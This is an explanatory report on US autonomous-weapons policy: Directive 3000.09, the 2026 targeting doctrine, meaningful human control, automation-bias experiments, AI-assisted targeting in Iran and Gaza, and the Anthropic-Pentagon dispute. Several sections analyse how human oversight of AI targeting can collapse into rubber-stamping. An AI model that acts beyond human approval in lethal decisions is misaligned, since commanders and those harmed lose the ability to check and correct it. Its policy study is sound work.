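| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Armed drones that lose contact | Semi-autonomous ones must not pick new targets | No such sentence |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect crewed vehicles and bases; must not select humans as targets | Also protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels; may select only objects |
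| Who approves | Same three officials at both stages, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Three at each stage, with the Vice Chairman in place of the Chairman |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | Covers the whole senior review, including its legal part |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow the department's AI principles |

Some of these changes tighten the policy. It now limits where a weapon may attack as well as for how long, which matters a great deal for a drone that can fly for hours. Reviewers must also now consider risks to non-targets. The change to the waiver is less alarming than it looks, because a separate clause still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

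Removing the sentence about lost contact is a more serious change. In 2012, designers had to make sure that an armed drone cut off from its crew would not start choosing targets by itself. Under the 2023 text, a drone intended to do so is still an autonomous weapon and still needs the senior review. But the explicit instruction to designers of ordinary, crew-controlled drones is gone, and jamming has often cut off such drones in the war in Ukraine.

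Most observers thought the new version changed little. Breaking Defense reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24 but added no major limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not radically changed and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. The rewrite was mostly a response to confusion, both among the public and inside the Pentagon. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had thought the review process blocked any development of autonomous weapons. The 2023 flow chart and working group were meant to correct that impression, so the revision probably made it easier to propose such weapons, even though it changed few of the rules.

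### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Directive covers weapons, while joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces choose what to attack, covers the whole targeting process. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but not public, though Bloomberg obtained the text and described it in June. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

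A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's systems as "human in the loop", meaning that "a human initiates actions". It predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", usually called "human on the loop". One sentence adds that the speed of war and the progress of enemies' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same publication warns that the armed forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It states that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. An appendix cautions that automation is no replacement for human thinking.

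Pentagon planners describe a human in the loop as a stage to leave behind, which suggests that the Pentagon doesn't regard it as a fixed limit. The official who promised Bloomberg that a human is "always" in the loop was responding to questions about this document. The document's description of current practice supports what officials say about the present. The passage about the future is not an order, and doctrine of this kind can't approve a weapon. Any system that attacks by itself would still need to go through the Directive's review.

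Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May that AI might one day determine which targets to hit, according to Sentinel Colorado. He said people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A weapon could be reliable enough to meet that condition without a person approving each strike.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

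On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about adopting AI faster, including rules for the companies that supply it. Section 3(a) gives the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and orders a review of it every year. The update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that respect the chain of command and the authority of those in charge of operations.

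Section 3(a) does not mention human judgment. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The closest it comes to a standard is a requirement that all AI in national security be "controllable", meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Taken literally, this would rule out drones that fly beyond radio contact, which the 2023 Directive permits. The White House probably didn't intend that, given how much of the memorandum is about removing barriers to deployment.

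The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December 2026 the Pentagon had published no new version and no news report had described one, so the public does not know whether an update exists or what it would change. Members of Congress may find out first, because since the 2024 budget year the law has required the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

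Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego (2026) argued in a letter to Hegseth that weaker testing would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy could provoke such accidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, in the hope that allies would then close their bases and airspace to American forces. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that the armed forces would put reliability first in any weapon they deployed. His confidence has some basis, since no commander wants a drone that attacks its own side. However, Hegseth, who must issue the update, argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ.

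### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rewrite was overdue, the Pentagon began planning an organisation that would multiply the number of weapons the policy covers. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The planning effort is called Project Agincourt.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command is still a proposal. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command, while National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and tell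 Congress afterwards. Both say the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, and the Senate would have to confirm the commander.

Nothing in these plans changes the Directive. "Autonomous" in the command's name also covers a lot of equipment that isn't used to kill and so needs no approval for lethal use, such as supply boats and reconnaissance drones. The practical difficulty is that the Pentagon designed its senior review for a handful of unusual weapons and, as of 2022, had never used it. Project Agincourt is to create a buying process that favors rapid testing and fielding, and the Army has been ordered to speed up work on autonomous artillery, missiles and similar weapons so that it can field them by the 2028 budget year. If many of these weapons can pick their own targets, either the four reviewing officials will have to examine far more of them, or more programs will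 use the exemption for weapons that officials intend to use only semi-autonomously.

### Nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 does not promise to keep a human in the loop, but in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to doing so for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Guidance accompanying a 2024 Biden memorandum then banned using AI to remove the human from those decisions.

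NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the ban. Its public text doesn't replace the ban, though a classified annex might. In remarks quoted by Lee, Trump told *Time* in April, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it", and called it a decision that a president has to make. Lee takes this to apply to lethal decisions generally. The remark fits nuclear weapons better, because presidents decide whether to launch those but do not approve each drone strike. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft defense bill would forbid AI from making any decision to launch.

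The nuclear commitment shows that American officials can write a strict rule when they choose to. Nuclear launches are rare and the president can take a few minutes to decide, so the rule has few drawbacks. Defenders of the flexible standard argue that the same isn't true of most other weapons.

### Why the Pentagon prefers a flexible standard

Missile defence is the clearest example. When dozens of missiles approach a ship at once, a crew that had to approve every shot would lose the ship. Few people dispute this, and most supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people accept it. But this is a reason for an exception, which the Directive already makes for defensive weapons that shoot at objects. It isn't a reason to make the standard equally flexible for a drone that hunts trucks or people.

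Jamming is a better reason for full autonomy. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has cut the links that other systems need. If a drone must wait for approval, an enemy can defeat it by jamming its signal. Ukraine showed a partial solution in June 2025, when it attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, the drones could keep adjusting their flight after losing the signal, while operators still picked the final target groups. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if its software only finishes an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. The Pentagon therefore needs full autonomy only when the link fails before anyone has found the target. That will often happen deep in enemy territory, so jamming is still a reason for full autonomy, but in fewer cases than supporters suggest.

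Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that entered use in February 2025 and can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. American officials have said they may be compelled to develop such weapons if competitors do. This argument also sways the public, as Gallup and others found when they told people that rivals were building AI weapons. But an enemy's use of a weapon doesn't show that it works well. Allen told Lee that Russia introduces AI faster because it cares less about civilian casualties and friendly fire, and that the United States still leads in performance.

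The last argument, made in another 2018 US government paper, is that automated identification and tracking can help weapons hit military objectives with less danger to civilians. If so, a rule that always required human approval would sometimes lead to more deaths, and many participants in the survey experiments whose opposition was conditional would side with the Pentagon. But the argument depends on proof, so it is hard to reconcile with the thinly staffed guidelines unit and the proposed cut to the testing office.

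### Objections to it

Critics object most often that an undefined standard can't restrain anyone. One specialist, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal that "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The Pentagon's defenders can reply that the officer who deploys a weapon does not decide what is appropriate, because senior officials have to verify it twice. This is a real check, but all of those officials work for the department that wants the weapon, and they don't publish their decisions, so courts, journalists and allies can't learn what level of judgment they accepted. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism without giving up flexibility by publishing a few worked examples, with the weapon's name removed if necessary.

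*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human-on-the-loop oversight collapses into "rubber-stamping" in real operations, because people defer to machines, have too little time and cannot keep up with the machine's speed. If this is right, the future the doctrine envisions, in which AI acts while a human monitors it, offers less protection than it appears to. But the same pressures would affect an officer who must approve each strike. The objection is to the pace of the operation, which a rule requiring approval would not slow.

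A commitment in an internal directive is also easy to withdraw. A deputy secretary signed the current version, and a successor could replace it at any time. That is why even Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 text, would like Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

The Directive leaves out several things, including decision-support software that plans an operation, ranks the targets and recommends which aircraft should strike. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, published by the Pentagon's own university, calls the Directive good and necessary but insufficient for recent AI. Just Security sees the same gap and predicts that autonomy may lie in a network of connected systems rather than in any single weapon. The Pentagon is already building such a network. On the day Bloomberg reported the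 new doctrine, the department announced a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised that human judgment would remain "at the center of every targeting decision". The Directive does not specify how much time an officer must have to look at a target, or what evidence the officer must see before approving it.

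## Meaningful human control and the approval of machine-made targets

Many states and campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control" that would set how much an officer must see and understand before a strike. Under this standard, people would have to understand, limit and answer for an attack as well as formally authorise it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, in *Killer Robots*, Article 36 (2013), a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, compared that promise with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine. The doctrine described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry considered it "only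 a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, and thought this could be "entirely legal".

The minister and the doctrine could both be right, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and a government can call that human control. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

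- Information. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why anyone or anything has proposed this particular object as a target.
- Action. A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

Article 36 was writing about robots, but its demand to know why an object is on the target list also applies when an officer reads a list that software has ranked.

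Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, made a similar demand to the Human Rights Council, according to International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memo for diplomats from November 2013, gave the example that people still use to explain the word "meaningful". Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but doesn't control the attack.

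Article 36 (2016) gave the fullest version in a paper for another UN meeting. It added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, and that people should be able to intervene in time. It also warned that the legal concept of "an attack" could broaden. The law requires a judgement about each attack, so if a commander can treat a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, one judgement covers them all, weakening the requirement.

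Others who borrowed the phrase often left out that warning. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each use of it. The difference matters because a government can have firm control over a weapon's design but very little over any one strike.

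### Two ways to fill it in

The ICRC approaches the problem through practical limits. Since nobody knows beforehand what an autonomous weapon will hit, the commander must, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. Nobody can do that for an open-ended mission, so the ICRC wants to reduce the number of things that could happen. Besides banning autonomous weapons that target people, it would ban those whose effects users cannot understand, predict or explain. The rest would face limits on:

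- the type of target, which must be military by nature;
- how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make;
- the situation, which must be one without civilians or civilian objects;
- supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback.

The drone that searches for rocket trucks for an hour would meet the time limit. It could fail the limit on targets, because an ordinary lorry loaded with rockets, like the bus that carries soldiers, is military only while it is used that way. It could also fail the limit on situations, because country roads usually have civilians on them.

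In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, drew on theories of free will about when a person controls an action well enough to deserve blame for it. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system must respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that if either were different its behaviour would differ too. One example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was reliable only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would label a husky in snow a wolf. A target recognition program could pass its tests in the same way and then fail in a new landscape.

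Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both conditions. If the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the software, then nobody has control in the required sense, even though everyone involved is behaving reasonably.

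Meeting the philosophers' conditions for meaningful human control does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town has control over it but is committing a crime.

| Condition | Article 36 | ICRC | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody understands the system | Technology is predictable, reliable and transparent to users | No weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict or explain | At least one person understands its capabilities and possible effects |
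| The facts can change the outcome | Users have accurate information about the target and its surroundings | Users allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike | The system responds to relevant facts and human moral reasons |
| Somebody answers for the result | Accountability for the commander and the wider system | People judge lawfulness and remain accountable for that judgement | The person who understands the system also accepts responsibility |
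| When a person must decide | For each attack, recently enough for the information to be good | Before activation, with supervision afterwards | No fixed moment |

The first three conditions are common ground. The real disagreement is over the last, and it matters most for weapons that act alone.

### An officer with a recommendation on the screen

All three accounts grew out of the argument over autonomous weapons, which dominated the previous decade of debate about AI in war, according to a submission published by the Asser Institute in 2025. The ICRC's position paper explicitly excludes decision-support software. The definitions were therefore not written for an officer who approves targets found by software. Such an officer easily meets them in one respect, because a person decides on each strike shortly before it happens.

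If the truck that software flagged and put at the top of a list had been carrying irrigation pipes, an officer who watched the video, or asked an analyst who had watched it, might have refused to approve the strike. An officer who saw only a label and a score would have made the same decision whatever was on the truck. The officer's signature is genuine in both cases, but only the first officer could have caught a mistake by the software.

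Understanding is harder to achieve, because the officer would need to know what sort of mistakes the program makes, including whether it has ever confused pipes with launch tubes, and very few officers will have helped build or test it. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes an officer in this position. At 2.47 in the morning, the officer receives a target from an ally's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, of which the legal adviser gets thirty. The officer improvises a procedure, questions the ally's intelligence staff over the radio, and approves the strike. It goes well, but the officer spends six months wondering whether that was luck.

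If a score of 0.94 means what it seems to mean, about six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong, and the score does not show whether this is one of them. To find out, the officer needs evidence that did not come from the model. The article proposes that, before a strike, legal advisers ask whether the target is lawful on the verification already held, leaving the AI aside. It also suggests a second officer for risky cases and a record of which model made the recommendation.

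In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC calls a person who attacks solely on the output of AI software a "human rubber stamp". It doesn't object to the software as long as a person considers all the information reasonably available, not only the software's output. It says careful use could help officers to find out where civilians are and choose less destructive weapons.

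### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It produces errors of omission, when people miss something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the system's bad advice. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, when people reject good advice because a machine gave it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants played a drone operator. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, agreeing with them half the time regardless of the correct answer. Participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

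The robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they still changed their answer in 58% of cases in the laboratory, where 135 people took part, and in 67% of cases online, where 423 did. In those cases their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, where they did worse than chance.

Some of this deference was sensible. Participants could no longer see the images, were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and never learned who had been right. Those who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. An officer with drone video can look again, and the researchers stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure. Still, participants usually abandoned their answers when the robot disagreed, even though they had committed to them before hearing from it. That should worry anyone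 designing a real procedure, because asking people to commit to an answer first is an obvious safeguard to try.

A test with future officers gave a more reassuring result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an aircraft identification exercise that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could revise their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

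Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They were also more selective, switching nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the source was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to them. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

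The researchers take this as evidence that military education helps, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own results allow another explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, but cadets had more reason to trust their own judgement. The exercise therefore cannot show whether cadets were wisely cautious about AI or just better at recognising aircraft. The cadets also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT, and solving a seven-second puzzle is different from spending a night on real targets.

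Skill and motivation also seem to affect automation bias in other studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The four that found no bias, and the three that found the weakest evidence of it, tested experts on tasks from their own work. Targeting officers are experts with a great deal at stake, which is a reason to expect less bias from them than from Holbrook's participants. But they also work under time pressure and fatigue, and the ICRC notes that stress makes the bias worse.

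Better software may not fix the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking. In a hypothetical case, a program wrongly flags ten targets in every hundred and alert officers catch six, so four bad strikes go ahead. If a better program wrongly flags only five, but officers who have learned to trust it catch just one, the number of bad strikes is the same.

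### What the numbers from Iran can show

The figures that people most often cite against human review come from the 2026 war with Iran. By the military's account, which Slingshot's pollsters used, AI helped to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. According to Mother Jones, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a congressional hearing in September that American forces had struck more than 3,000 targets in the first week and 13,000 by the ceasefire, 38 days into the war. Over the 38 days, that is about one target every four minutes.

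The time available for each target is the length of the period, multiplied by the number of teams working at once, divided by the number of targets. The 86-second figure holds only if one team did all the work. The table assumes that every team's desk is staffed around the clock. Its second row uses the Pentagon's claim of 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

| Reported total | 1 team | 10 teams | 50 teams | 100 teams |
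|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 3,000 targets in 7 days | 3 minutes 22 seconds | 34 minutes | 2 hours 48 minutes | 5 hours 36 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours |

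The time people could spend on each target therefore depends on how many of them were working, which the reported totals leave out. Research on Maven from before the war, cited by Kahn and colleagues, suggests how much that number could vary. An American Army corps with twenty people matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. If they worked twelve-hour shifts and had to process 1,000 targets in a day, a staff of two thousand could spend 24 hours of working time on each target, and a staff of twenty about 14 minutes. The worry that people spend only seconds on each target is close to the truth if American commanders used Maven to reduce staff, but it may be far off if they kept the staff and used Maven to reduce drudgery.

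Even an accurate count of the teams would not show how much review each target received. Staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, without time pressure. Several targets may have been buildings in one compound, which a single review could cover. An average also doesn't show whether reviewers spent more time on an office in a town than on a radar station in the desert. Approval can also be a bottleneck. If there were fifty teams of analysts but only five commanders who could approve targets, each commander would have had about seven minutes per target on the first day, however long the analysts had taken.

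The share of recommended targets that reviewers rejected would be better evidence of human control. If they rejected none in a thousand, either the software was almost perfect or the reviewers weren't really checking. An armed force could find out which by slipping known false targets into the list during exercises and counting how many its officers caught.

### Maven, Minab and Lavender

US Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The American company Palantir builds the system, and Anthropic's Claude works inside it. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV says that Anthropic's tools were used for operations in Iran. Officials insist that people made every decision to strike, and no public evidence contradicts them.

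Much less is known about what those people saw. Mother Jones quotes a Military Times report that Maven ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, legal reviewers start from a fluent draft written by the same system that proposed the target. They then have to look for reasons against the strike, rather than look for reasons to justify it and perhaps find none. The automation bias experiments suggest that looking for reasons against is harder. The report doesn't say how thoroughly lawyers rework the drafts, so this is a concern about the arrangement, not proof of a failure.

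The Pentagon's claim about Grok deserves more caution. Cameron Stanley made it as part of the administration's case that Elon Musk's data centres are important to national security, so he had a reason to make Grok's role sound large. He didn't explain in the statement what Grok did.

The strike on the girls' school in Minab shows how hard it is to judge AI's role from outside. The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Mother Jones reports more than 150 dead, while Bloomberg gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The figures may be compatible, since Bloomberg's covers only children, but neither report explains how its figure was reached. The Pentagon announced an investigation.

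Early coverage concentrated on whether Claude had picked the school, which remains unsettled. A program could have misread an image or passed on an old record that people had got wrong, or AI might not have been involved at all. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent such mistakes, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anything odd. But if officials are right that a person approves every strike, a person approved this one. The Minab strike is therefore better evidence about how well human approval works as a safeguard than about what AI does, even if investigators find that no AI was involved.

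Israel's Lavender system raises the same question about people instead of buildings. In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the army relied heavily on Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. Feldstein put the number of people listed in the war's first weeks at 37,000. The most damaging claim was that officers spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving it.

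The Israel Defense Forces acknowledged that Lavender exists. According to The Cove, they described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied that it replaces human analysis and called the reported figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, also consider the claim that reviews took only seconds likely incorrect. They say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

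That correction moves the problem to an earlier stage. If commanders chose a low threshold, whoever set it had more influence over who died than any later officer. Policy also seems to have mattered more than the number of names. If reviews were as short as the six officers said, the size of the list was not the reason, because a hundred reviewers working eight hours a day could give each of 37,000 names ten minutes in about eight days, or an hour in about 46.

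People are also harder to verify as targets than vehicles. A reviewer can recognise a launcher by sight, but membership of an armed group leaves no reliable mark on a person, and someone who fought last month may since have been wounded or have surrendered. A reviewer who looks at a photograph for an hour may learn no more than one who looks for twenty seconds. Different information would help, but an officer can lack it even with plenty of time.

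### Three objections

The most common objection to the term "meaningful human control" is that "meaningful" can mean whatever the speaker likes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a philosophy paper from 2025, still describes the concept as vague and contested in law. Article 36 answered the objection in 2016, arguing that every alternative, including "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient", is just as vague until somebody defines what it requires. It chose "meaningful" as a placeholder to get diplomats to discuss what kind of control they wanted.

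Defending "meaningful human control" as a placeholder was more convincing in 2016 than it is a decade later, because a placeholder is supposed to be replaced. In some areas it has given way to specific tests, such as whether a weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature, whether it shuts down after an hour, and whether anyone can recall it. The law of war also contains other vague terms. No formula defines when civilian harm becomes "excessive", yet armies still train officers to judge it. The objection that the term is too vague is stronger for decision support, since nobody has agreed even roughly how much evidence or time makes an approval meaningful.

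Another objection is that people also make terrible decisions. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. On that account, deferring to the system would have saved everyone on board.

Supporters of human control can accept this, because none of the definitions requires an officer to distrust software. They require that the officer can tell when to trust it, and a crew that ignores a correct reading fails that requirement just as a crew that obeys a wrong one does. Human control is harder to defend when a system is more accurate than its supervisors and their interventions mostly add mistakes. The argument for control then has to rest on responsibility instead of accuracy, or on the view that people owe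 it to each other to make the decision to kill rather than leave it to a machine. Many of the Americans in the drone experiments did not hold that view firmly once the machine made fewer errors.

The most serious objection to requiring human approval of each attack is that people can exercise control through design and planning instead. Roorda, a legal scholar whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argues that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedure will use an autonomous weapon only where it will do as intended. Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* also argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use.

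Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon without pulling the trigger, just as a driver who chose to get drunk is still to blame for a crash he was incapable of avoiding at the time. They disagree with him about whether commanders have such control in practice. In their view, a general who deploys an autonomous weapon has to understand its accuracy, how it will behave among the particular people and buildings around it, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off in time. A procedure can require commanders to understand all this without making them able to.

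Roorda's argument works well for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, where a planner can foresee nearly everything the weapon might do, but badly for a drone searching farmland for an afternoon. The ICRC's limits roughly separate the two cases, because under them planning counts as control only where little can change after launch.

If control can be exercised through design, as the objection holds, then the people who choose a program's confidence threshold, or decide whether its screen shows the evidence or only a score, are exercising control over killing and should answer for those choices. Supporters of the objection seldom draw this conclusion. Article 36's scheme already extends accountability beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology, but in practice the approval is still in the officer's name.

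## Whether AI companies may restrict military use

AI companies can also limit how militaries use their models by writing restrictions into contracts. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two such restrictions on Claude, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered Claude removed from its systems.

Anthropic's lawsuits made many of the two sides' emails and memoranda public. The fullest collection is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin. She ruled for Anthropic, but based most of her account on undisputed facts.

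### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Neither limit ruled out AI decision support, and the Maven targeting system used Claude.

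In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

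"All lawful uses" excludes little here, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would hardly have constrained the Pentagon at the time, and the quarrel was over who had the right to set them. But the April targeting doctrine, which says American forces might need "completely autonomous systems", suggests that the Pentagon also wanted to keep the option of using them.

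### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

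Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

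Michael had set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that its terms restricted the department more than the law did, that it had become hostile in the press, and that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained the last charge by saying that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. This is the Pentagon's strongest example, because a crew under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. But it was also an offer to relax a limit that would otherwise have been absolute.

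### Two lawsuits under two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. The law at issue in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By August the government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. Judge Lin found that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a delivered model. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down the designation and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

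The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 25 September, two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon. They held that the law requires no malice, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if nobody at the company does anything to the model afterwards. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

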